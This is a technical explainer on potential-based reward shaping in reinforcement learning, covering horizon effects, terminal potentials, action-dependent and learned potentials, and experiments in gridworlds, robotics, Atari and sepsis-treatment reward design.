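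A designer who knew V would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is a guess at V. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated that the agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

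### What a short-sighted planner gains

A planner with a horizon of H steps adds up the task rewards it can foresee, and shaping contributes γ^H Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same for every plan. The planner therefore chooses the plan with the highest

task reward over H steps + γ^H Φ(state after H steps).

The potential thus acts as an estimate of the value beyond the horizon. The designer of a tree search would otherwise supply this estimate by scoring the states where the search stops.

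From d = 10 and with a horizon of three, all eight sequences of moves earn no task reward, so without shaping they tie. With Φ = −d, the scores depend on where each sequence ends:

| Distance after three moves | Number of sequences | Score with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3.21 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.27 |
| 11 | 3 | −0.67 |
| 13 | 1 | −2.61 |

The planner drives toward the dock. At d = 1, docking at once scores 2, while backing away, returning and then docking scores 1.98, so the planner docks. The one-sided bonus made the same planner back away forever. Bahrpeyma describes a more elaborate use by Eck and colleagues (2016), who planned for agents that couldn't observe their full situation. They defined the potential over the agents' beliefs to give guidance about rewards beyond the planning horizon.

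A short-sighted planner depends on the accuracy of this estimate. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the dock, and a sofa forces the robot to make two moves away before it can get closer. With a horizon of one, the robot stands still, because that earns 0.10 and moving away loses points. It needs a horizon of five for a plan to leave it one cell closer than where it started. The theorem guarantees that driving around the sofa remains the best plan when the horizon is unlimited, but not when the horizon ends before the detour brings the robot closer to the dock than where it began.

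### When the utility function is indifferent

Shaping can't supply a goal that the utility function lacks. With the step penalty at d = 12 and no reward for docking, driving from d = 10 to the dock and waiting there earns a task reward of 0, as does standing still at d = 10 forever. Shaping with Φ = −d adds 10 to both, so a planner with an unlimited horizon remains indifferent between them.

A planner with a short horizon still drives toward the dock. If its horizon H is at least ten, it scores a plan that ends at the dock 10 × 0.99^H higher than standing still. The difference is 9.04 for a horizon of ten, 3.66 for 100 and 0.0004 for 1,000. The planner approaches the dock only because its horizon is limited, so its reason for doing so disappears as it improves and looks further ahead.

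Small costs expose this. Suppose each move also uses electricity worth 0.01 points, while standing still costs nothing. With a horizon of three, the robot drives from d = 10 to d = 2, because it needs all three moves to get as close as possible. At d = 2 it has a step to spare, so it can wait one step and then drive. This brings it just as close by the end of the plan but delays the electricity cost, which discounting makes slightly smaller. After waiting, the robot plans again and waits again, so it never reaches the dock.

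In this example the robot stops at a distance one less than its horizon, so with a horizon of eight it stops at d = 7. With a horizon of eleven or more it never leaves d = 10. If docking earned 1 point, waiting at d = 2 would lower the discounted reward by about 0.01 and save only 0.0002 in electricity, so the robot would dock without delay.

### Starting values and search costs

If a learner keeps a table of values, the designer can get the effect of shaping without changing any reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward F with one that receives only the task reward but starts with each table entry higher by Φ(s). Given the same sequence of experiences, both learners update their tables by the same amounts throughout learning.

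Consider the first step from d = 10 to d = 9, with a learning rate of 0.5. The shaped learner starts with a table of zeros and receives 1.09, so it raises its entry by 0.545. The other learner starts at −10 for d = 10 and −9 for d = 9. It receives no reward, but its correction is

0.5 × [0 + 0.99 × (−9) − (−10)] = 0.545.

Its entry becomes −9.455, which is still exactly 10 below the shaped learner's. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state. Wiewiora notes that nearly all common rules do this, including taking the best action, taking it most of the time and otherwise exploring at random, and using the softmax formula to give better actions a higher probability.

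He concludes that a designer with a table of discrete states should simply set the starting values. If the learner uses a continuous function instead, shaping may still have an advantage, because the designer can define Φ using information the learner's function can't represent. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

Wiewiora also warns that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible, starting values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Because potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting those starting values, a badly chosen potential can cause the same delay, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

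Path planning contains the same idea. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest route across a map by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest cost so far. A* search instead extends the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate h of the cost remaining. Apart from ties, Dijkstra's algorithm extends routes in the same order as A* if every cost c is replaced by

c + h(next) − h(current).

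The intermediate estimates cancel along a route, leaving its ordinary cost plus h(end) − h(start). All routes from the same start to the goal end with h = 0, so their costs change by the same amount and the lowest-cost route stays the same. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, a reward of −c and Φ = −h.

In the corridor, suppose each move costs 1 and h is the distance to the dock. Moves toward the dock now cost 0 and moves away cost 2. The search goes straight from d = 10 to the dock and examines eleven cells. With the original costs, it would search equally far in both directions and examine about twenty. The altered costs must not be negative, so h must never fall by more than the cost of the move.

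### What happens when a run ends

If a run ends after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(last state) remains in the total. The agent influences where it ends up, so this term can change which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. To remove this term, Grześ (2017) proposed setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

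Suppose the owner installs a second dock, worth 2 points, five cells behind the robot at d = 15. From d = 10 the new dock is the better choice, because it is worth 1.92 after discounting and the old one is worth 0.91. If the designer keeps Φ = −d everywhere, the shaping total is 0.99⁵ × (−15) + 10, or −4.26, for the trip to the new dock and 10 for the trip to the old one, so the robot goes to the wrong dock. If the designer sets Φ to zero at both docks, the shaping total is 10 for both trips and the robot goes to the new dock.

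#### Every ending earns the same shaping total

The rule also applies when a run ends in disaster. Suppose there is an open stairwell next to the robot at d = 10, and a fall ends the run with a task reward of 0. The fall raises the potential from −10 to 0, which earns 10 points at once. Docking is still better over the full run, because it earns 10.91. But docking is beyond the reach of a planner with a horizon below ten, and no other sequence of moves within that horizon earns as much as falling. The planner will therefore choose the fall unless the task reward penalizes it.

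*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a navigation grid with lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that its lowest value is −1. An agent at half the greatest distance from the goal earns a shaping reward of 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for stepping toward the goal.

Raising the potential by a constant doesn't solve the problem. The paper shows that adding c to all non-terminal potentials changes the reward for each step before the last by −c(1 − γ) and the reward for the last step by −c. With c = 10, the potential at d = 1 becomes 9, and it must drop to zero when the robot docks. Docking therefore scores 1 − 9 = −8 points, while standing still for three steps scores −0.27, so a planner with a horizon of three never docks. Docking scores higher only if the horizon is at least 219 steps.

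#### Time limits

Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the potential of the last state then biases the objective. The bias shrinks as the step limit grows, because the last potential is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, it is discounted to about 4 per cent of its value with a limit of 324 steps, but only to 82 per cent with a limit of 20.

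Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes the bias, but it also makes shaping unhelpful to some learners. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with a reward only at the goal. After this change, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. A learner that compares runs only by their total return again can't tell which of these runs came closer. The individual shaping rewards still differ between steps toward the goal and steps away from it, so shaping helps only learners that use rewards step by step. The paper's method does not set the final potentials to zero, so the bias remains.

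### Potentials for actions, times and advice

A designer may want to recommend an action without having to score the states. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the potential to pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The shaped value of an action is now its old value minus Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the learner must therefore add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

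Suppose the designer advises rolling toward the dock by setting Φ to 1 for that action and to 0 for rolling away. At d = 10, the true values of the two actions are 0.914 and 0.895. After shaping they are −0.086 and 0.895, so a fully trained learner that omitted the correction would roll away from the dock.

#### Potentials that change over time

A designer may also want to improve the potential during learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters:

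F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s).

Suppose the potential changes from −d to −2d while the robot moves from d = 10 to d = 9. The correct reward for this step is 0.99 × (−18) + 10, or −7.82, and the reward for the next step toward the dock is 0.99 × (−16) + 18, or 2.16. The potential at d = 9 cancels as before. Using the old potential for both ends of the first step would give a reward of 1.09, which is 8.91 too much. The error is 0.99 points for every cell between the robot and the dock, so a robot that could predict the change could collect extra reward by being far from the dock when it happens.

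According to Bahrpeyma, the proof also requires the potentials to stay within fixed bounds and the potential at the end of a run not to depend on the agent's last action. He notes that a learner that stores and reuses old experiences breaks the cancellation if it keeps the old potential for the first state but recalculates the second. It can instead recalculate both with the current potential, but then each change to the potential gives the learner a new shaped problem.

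#### Turning any advice into a potential

Advice often takes the form of a bonus, such as 1 point for each move toward the dock. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way of turning any bonus A(s, a) into a potential. The agent learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), in which the bonus appears with a minus sign. Once this table has settled under a given policy, it satisfies, on average,

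Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward is a potential difference that equals the advice on average.

This equality is also the method's weakness. If the agent receives the advice as a reward at every step, it learns the best policy for the task reward plus the advice. One-sided advice to move toward the dock would make the robot pace again. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated that the conversion can change the optimal policy. The learner could add Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action, but once all the values have converged, this would cancel the advice along with its bias.

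Behboudian and colleagues' method, PIES, gives the advice explicitly and reduces its weight to zero during training. This protects the final policy without requiring the advice to be a potential difference.

Another approach is to give the agent a bonus and take it back later. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching (2024), which subtracts every bonus in full by the end of the run, adjusted for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 0.2 points for picking up an unnecessary key would lose 0.2/0.99¹⁰, or 0.22 points, ten steps later. The two amounts cancel when discounted to the start of the run, so the agent gains nothing from the detour. The schedule for taking bonuses back must not depend on what the agent does afterwards.

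### Which changes to a reward preserve what

Other changes to a reward besides potential-based shaping also leave optimal policies unchanged, and a designer might want to preserve more than optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward preserve which things computed from it. The table covers three changes. The Boltzmann policy chooses better actions with higher probability, according to how much better they are.

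| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Boltzmann policy | Ranking of complete runs | Ranking of parts of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Preserved | Changed | Preserved | Preserved |
| Add a potential difference | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved if all starting states have the same potential | Can change |
| Shift reward between chance outcomes of one action | Preserved | Preserved | Can change | Can change |

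Doubling the rewards doubles the gaps between actions, so the Boltzmann policy picks the best one more often. Adding a potential difference leaves those gaps unchanged, but it changes a run's total by an amount that depends on where the run starts. A run that starts at d = 10 gains 10 points and one that starts at d = 5 gains 5. This doesn't affect the best policy, but it can matter when a program infers the reward from people's choices between pairs of runs. If the runs are complete and start with equal potentials, those choices can't reveal whether someone has added a potential difference. Choices between short fragments can, because the added difference raises the reward for a single step toward the dock from 0 points to 1.09.

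The change in the last row is safe only if the designer knows the probabilities, while a potential difference stays safe when they change. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on half of its attempts to roll toward the dock. The designer can add 1 point whenever the robot moves and subtract 1 whenever it slips without changing the average reward for an attempt. On a better floor, where the wheels slip one time in ten, this adds an average of 0.8 points to each attempt, and the robot may earn the most by rolling back and forth indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a change can make the average rewards arbitrary wherever a new environment's probabilities differ from the original ones.

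### When the optimum should change

Preserving the optimum is a mistake if the task reward favours the wrong behaviour or leaves the agent indifferent. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) gave up policy invariance for this reason in *MEDR*. Their method, medR, designs rewards for agents that learn treatment decisions from hospital records. They tested it on decisions about fluids and blood-pressure drugs for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients and dialysis doses for 857.

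The obvious task reward is survival. Xu and colleagues argue that it is a poor teacher, because a strong patient may survive bad treatment and a very ill patient may die despite the best care. It also ignores the quality of recovery and the harm done by aggressive treatment. They left survival out of the reward and used it, together with a score for organ failure, to help select the best of twenty candidate reward functions written by a language model. Each candidate has the form

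γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of treatment).

Here Φ is a health score based on measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks over the stay, to discourage the agent from keeping patients in intensive care. The factor λ sets the weight of the treatment cost.

This reward does change the optimum, but not quite as intended. Xu and colleagues show that the health terms cancel over a stay of T steps, leaving

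γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) − λ × (discounted cost of all treatment).

They then relate the reward to a constrained problem with an infinite horizon, where the last potential vanishes. In that version, the patient's health does not affect which policy is best, and the best policy is to treat as little as possible. Setting the last potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, would have the same effect.

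If the last potential stays in place, health counts, but maybe very little. In the sample function for sepsis, each step is an hour, γ is 0.99 and the health score loses half its weight every 48 hours. After 72 hours, the difference between the worst and the best possible score is worth 0.17 points. An hour on the lowest dose of a single drug is penalised by 0.06 points at the start of the stay, so the penalty for three such hours is larger than the reward for a complete recovery. An agent that optimised this reward without restrictions would give almost no treatment.

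The agents in the study were not free to do that. For sepsis and ventilation, Xu and colleagues used a learning method that keeps to actions doctors commonly took in similar situations. The agents may also have responded mainly to immediate changes in the health score, as a short-sighted planner would.

The reported results don't show whether the treatments are better. For sepsis, the estimated return was −12.4 with medR, −13.1 with a reward based on organ failure and −54.5 for the doctors' decisions. But these estimates use another reward written by a language model and do not measure survival. In the dialysis task, medR scored −34.7 and a plain survival reward scored −35.0, and their wide confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. No patient received treatment chosen by any of these agents.

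To make an agent pursue recovery, a designer has to include recovery in the task reward, just as the designer of the vacuum cleaner has to reward docking. For example, the agent could receive enough points for the patient's condition at discharge to outweigh the cost of the treatment that recovery requires. A potential difference could then guide the agent along the way without changing that trade-off.

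## When does potential-based shaping speed up learning, and when does it hurt?

Adding a potential difference leaves the best policy unchanged but affects how long the agent takes to find it. In the earliest experiments, shaping sped up learning. Ng and colleagues trained agents on the slippery grid from the previous section, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. They compared no shaping with two potentials: their estimate of the value function and half of that estimate. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that distance potentials greatly improved training efficiency in such gridworlds.

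In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. With n flags collected, and t as an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, Ng and colleagues' first potential was

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5.

Each flag raises this potential by a fifth of t, from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag. The potential is constant between flags, so it rewards the agent for collecting a flag but doesn't guide it toward the next one. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate.

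The first grid had no walls, so the distance in rows and columns equaled the length of the shortest path. In most places where robots move, the two differ.

### A test with walls and lava

Nodirjon Khabibullaev and Rajat Dandekar added obstacles in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using two MiniGrid tasks on a 9 × 9 grid. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal. LavaCrossing replaces the wall with a line of lava that also has one opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The layout changes every episode. The agent has 324 steps to reach the goal and earns up to 1 point for reaching it, with less for arriving later.

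The agent sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells from its own viewpoint and has no memory. It learns with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared four main rewards:

- the task reward alone
- a potential based on straight-line distance, rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal
- a potential with the same range based on the shortest path around walls and lava
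- a one-sided bonus for straight-line progress, with no loss for moving away

They made 160 training runs of 3 million steps, ten for each condition, and published their measures and main statistical tests before starting. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Added reward | LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 view | LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 view | SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 view | SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 view |
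|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

On LavaCrossing, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than both the unshaped agents and those with the straight-line potential. Their lead over the unshaped agents was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on LavaCrossing, and it slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

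Early in training, the unshaped agents ended most LavaCrossing episodes in the lava. After about 100,000 steps, they mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88 per cent of those episodes they hadn't crossed the lava line. They had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the opening. The shortest-path potential helped with this because it rises along the route through the opening. With this potential and the larger view, 6 per cent of the final test episodes ran out of time before the crossing, compared with 23 per cent with the straight-line potential. On SimpleCrossing, shaping had little to improve because the unshaped agents already did well.

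The agent did not learn its task in any of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever is worth up to about 2 points, roughly as much as the agent can get by reaching the goal.

The shortest-path potential comes from a complete map that the agent never sees. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of delivering it as a shaping reward. They also used just one PPO configuration and two small tasks.

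### Distance that ignores walls

Straight-line distance has a problem that roboticists know from artificial potential fields. In that method, the designer gives every position a number that falls toward the goal and rises near obstacles, and the robot moves in the direction that lowers the number fastest. Φ uses the same idea with the opposite sign.

Suppose a robot is at the middle of a wall seven cells wide, and its goal is directly on the other side, two cells away. Every possible move increases the straight-line distance to the goal, so the robot stays where it is. To get around the wall, it would have to move four cells sideways, which raises the distance from 2 to about 4.5. The shortest path takes ten moves, and each one reduces the remaining path length.

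A robot that moves downhill on a potential function can get stuck in a local minimum, a low point that isn't the goal. Adding terms that push the robot away from obstacles can create more of these minima. A navigation function has none, so a robot that follows it downhill always reaches the goal. The true remaining path length is one example, but computing it amounts to solving the path-planning problem first.

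A shaped learner can still find the detour by exploring, and the detour remains the best plan. But if Φ is minus the straight-line distance and γ = 0.99, the learner loses about 2.3 points over the four sideways moves. It has to get through that loss by chance before it discovers that the route is worth taking. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the choice of distance mattered even more. At 9 metres per second, the drone never succeeded with straight-line distance but succeeded about 44 per cent of the time with shortest-path distance. However, the drone's reward wasn't an exact potential difference.

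Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a repelling term, lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.12 in every cell next to lava. Average success on LavaCrossing with the larger view barely changed, going from 0.45 to 0.47, and early deaths did not decrease. The opening lies in the line of lava, so the penalty also covers the only way through. And because the shaping reward is a difference in potential, the agent gets the penalty back when it leaves the cell, even if it leaves by falling into the lava.

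### Deaths during learning

Shaping made the agents die more often early in training. The table gives the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| Added reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, because a fall into the lava immediately earns shaping reward, like the vacuum cleaner's fall down the stairwell. Both potentials have this side effect, so it can't fully explain why the straight-line potential did so much worse. That potential probably also draws agents toward lava that lies between them and the goal.

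Only 7.7 per cent of early episodes with the one-sided bonus ended in lava, the lowest share of any condition, but those agents were circling and never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the shortest-path potential died more often than unshaped agents at first but ended up with the highest success rate. This trade-off may be worthwhile in a simulation, but every fall would damage a physical robot, and the guarantee about the best policy doesn't cover damage during learning.

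### Agents that learned to loop

On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while the other seven ended with success rates of 94 to 100 per cent. The agents in the failed runs went around in loops until time ran out. To see whether the shaping reward itself could be the cause, Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

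The first part rewards progress, and the second is added at every step, even if the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. If Φ is negative, the second part is positive and largest far from the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays as far away as it started collects 3.24 points from the second part over 324 steps, before discounting, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 0.1.

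Looping still has no advantage in total discounted reward over a whole episode. But PPO learns from short stretches of experience, and in this set-up it also rescales rewards by their typical size. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time earned 2.51 to 2.77 points before discounting, while episodes that reached the goal earned 2.11 to 2.14. This fits the idea that the per-step term taught the agents to loop.

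To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. This put the potential mostly between 0 and 1 and made the per-step term a small penalty. Two of the ten new runs still never learned, while all ten unshaped runs learned. The agents also looped about as often as before. The per-step term therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

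One candidate involves the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the value of each state. PPO adjusts the policy according to the critic's error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic has learned the shaped values, V − Φ. With shaping, the error is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

An exact potential difference affects the policy updates only until the critic has learned Φ, because the potentials then cancel. But an agent with a small view may see the same thing in two places at different distances from the goal. The critic then can't learn the right Φ for both, so part of the shaping reward never cancels. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that this, or the rescaling of the rewards, may have caused the loops, but they didn't test either explanation. Their main test of view size found no evidence that it changes how much shaping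 helps.

### How a constant can decide what the agent tries next

Adding a constant to a potential can't change the best policy if terminal potentials stay at zero, but it changes which actions look good at first. Müller and Kudenko analyse this for Q-learning in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If every table entry starts at Q₀, the first update raises an entry only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. The learner then tends to repeat actions whose entries have risen. A helpful potential should therefore make the shaped reward higher than this threshold for steps toward the goal and lower for steps away from the goal.

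Even a potential that always rises toward the goal can fail this test. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in a corridor of 200 cells, the table starts at zero, γ is 0.99 and the potential rises evenly from 0 at the far end to 1 near the dock. Each step toward the dock raises Φ by 0.005, so its shaping reward is

0.99(Φ + 0.005) − Φ = 0.00495 − 0.01Φ.

This is negative in the half of the corridor nearer the dock, so the first update there lowers the entry for the correct action. If the potential instead runs from −1 to 0, steps toward the dock always earn a positive reward, but so do steps away from it in the far half. A learner that tries a step away first will then repeat it.

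Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential has this problem when the steps are small enough. They reduce it by using an exponential potential, such as 32^Φ in place of Φ. In the corridor, each step toward the dock then multiplies the potential by about 1.017. This more than offsets discounting by 0.99, so the shaping reward is always positive for steps toward the dock and negative for steps away.

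The potential must also stay within a limited range, because it drops to zero when the episode ends. With a goal reward of 1 and starting values of 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. A potential above 1 makes the step onto the goal look like a loss, and one below 0 makes ending the episode in the wrong place look like a gain, as it did in the lava.

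Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shifted potential would have made falling into lava a loss, but they tested it only on SimpleCrossing. With the shift, the agent lost 0.92 points of shaping reward on the last step to the goal. The task reward for arriving offsets that loss only if the agent gets there within about 30 steps, so an untrained agent that stumbled onto the goal later received a negative reward for its last step. After 500,000 training steps, five of the ten runs still succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with three of ten before the shift.

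#### The same shift in three tasks

A constant can also cancel a reward given at every step. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of all non-terminal states increases the reward by b on every step that doesn't end the episode. Müller and Kudenko recommend setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual reward per step.

They tested this in a gridworld with γ = 0.95 and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was at the goal, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting values. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching b was again the only one that worked, but its results varied widely, with some of the five runs succeeding quickly and others failing.

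If values start at 0, cancelling a penalty of 1 per step requires b = 1, which lowers the potentials by 20. Any ending then earns about 20 points, and Müller and Kudenko counted running out of time as an ending. This can explain why some learners kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

Two standard control tasks show the same effect in opposite directions. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the potential was highest when the pole was upright. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step until it drives an underpowered car out of a valley, and the potential was the car's speed. Müller and Kudenko trained a neural-network version of Q-learning ten times for each shift.

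In Cart Pole, any positive constant b kept the agent's score close to zero, while a b of zero or less made learning faster than no shaping. In Mountain Car, b = 1 gave the best results. With γ = 0.99, setting b to 1 makes every ending worth about 100 extra points. This probably explains the difference, because an early ending means failure in Cart Pole but escape in Mountain Car. A designer choosing b therefore has to consider how episodes end as well as what each step earns.

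### A running robot

These tasks are small, and the results differ somewhat for a humanoid robot. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated robot to run while following speed and turning commands. The learner controlled ten leg joints. Its basic reward covered the commands, smooth movement, effort and safety limits.

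Jeon and colleagues then added three terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. In one version, the robot received these as direct rewards, paid at every moment according to its current posture. In another, it received only the change in each term. They trained each version ten times and compared them by the basic reward alone:

- The potential-based version scored slightly higher and learned slightly faster, but the difference was marginal.
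- The variance between runs was 0.95 with potential-based terms, 1.91 with direct terms and 2.03 with neither.
- Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of added term corrected the gait.
- The average body height was 0.596 metres with the direct terms and 0.639 metres with the potential-based ones.

The designer had guessed at a good running height. With direct terms, the robot held almost exactly that height, but with potential-based terms it ran about 4 centimetres taller and earned more of the basic reward.

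When Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of a single term by factors from 0.1 to 10, the results also changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct terms. Heavily weighted direct terms made the robot run worse to earn more of the added reward. This was especially true of the term for keeping the body upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

The possible totals make this difference plausible. With γ = 0.99, a direct reward of 1 per step for good posture adds up to 100 points if the robot holds the posture forever, whereas an exact potential difference adds the same total whatever the robot does. Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of the exact form because they found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable. Their version equals the exact form plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is the direct reward at 1 per cent of its weight,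 so holding good posture forever adds about 1 point. This version loses the guarantee, but it also removes the per-step term that Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined.

For this robot, shaping reduced the work of tuning more than it reduced training time. A designer who doesn't know the right body height can make a rough guess and let the basic reward correct it.

### Potentials from the learner and from vision-language models

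When a designer lacks even a rough guess at a good potential, Adamczyk and colleagues propose taking it from the learner. At each point in training, the potential is η times the learner's current estimate of the state's value, where η is a number the designer chooses. This requires no knowledge of the task and changes only one line of code.

The best action in a state has estimated value V(s), so on a step with no task reward, the ordinary correction to that estimate is proportional to γV(s′) − V(s). The shaping reward is η times this difference, which makes the total correction 1 + η times as large. With η = 2, the learner adjusts these estimates three times as fast, much as it would with a higher learning rate. This potential adds no new information about the goal, so it can't guide the learner toward a reward it has never found.

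Adamczyk and colleagues tested values of η from 0 to 10 on 40 Atari video games, with five training runs per setting. Across all games, a value of about 2 gave the best results over 10 million steps. They also report the gain in each game, using whichever of the six non-zero values worked best in that game. Even if η had no effect, the best of six settings would beat the unshaped one by luck six times out of seven, or in about 34 of the 40 games. The result across all games at a fixed η is therefore better evidence.

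The convergence proof also doesn't cover the value of η that worked best in the experiments. It shows that the learner's table converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.99 the upper limit is 0.005, and the best value was about 400 times that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the table may still converge for larger values, but this isn't guaranteed.

#### Asking a model which picture is closer to the goal

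Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, derive the potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images. The model receives a short description of the goal and two pictures from the robot's training, and picks the picture closer to the goal. A second network learns from these choices to give preferred pictures higher scores. The potential is this score squeezed between 0 and 0.9, so that it stays below the goal reward of 1.

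The experiments covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per method. For comparison, some runs used scores learned from the model's answers directly as the reward, as in the earlier method RL-VLM-F. The model's accuracy was measured on 10,000 ordered pairs of pictures per task. Always naming the same position would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Score as a potential, against no shaping | Score as a direct reward |
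|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse than no shaping |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse than no shaping |

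The vision-language model's wrong answers did little harm when they entered through a potential, which had also limited the damage from a poor guess with the running robot. The direct reward hindered learning when 70 per cent of the model's answers were correct and helped when 55 per cent were, so the model's accuracy doesn't predict well when the direct reward will cause trouble.

It is less clear why the potentials helped. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers with correct ones, then reversed a chosen share of them. In 20 runs per setting on the door task, learning became faster once at least 60 per cent of the answers were correct. Even when every answer was wrong, the shaped agents started more slowly but ended up ahead of the unshaped ones. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the changing rewards made the agents explore more efficiently. If so, part of the benefit is unrelated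 to the direction of the goal, like the benefit that Sorg and colleagues' bird got from a reward for neglected actions.

### How much experience can shaping save?

The experiments suggest that shaping helps when the potential lets the learner recognise the right action sooner. Laud (2004) formalises this idea with the reward horizon in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A problem has a reward horizon of H if, in every state a near-optimal policy can visit, any action that looks nearly best over the next H steps is also nearly best in the long run.

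If the robot in the corridor is rewarded only for docking and starts ten cells away, its reward horizon is 10. If the potential is minus the distance to the dock, the horizon drops to 1, because a first step toward the dock earns more than a first step away from it. With the sofa in the way, the straight-line potential gives a horizon of 5, so it still helps, but less.

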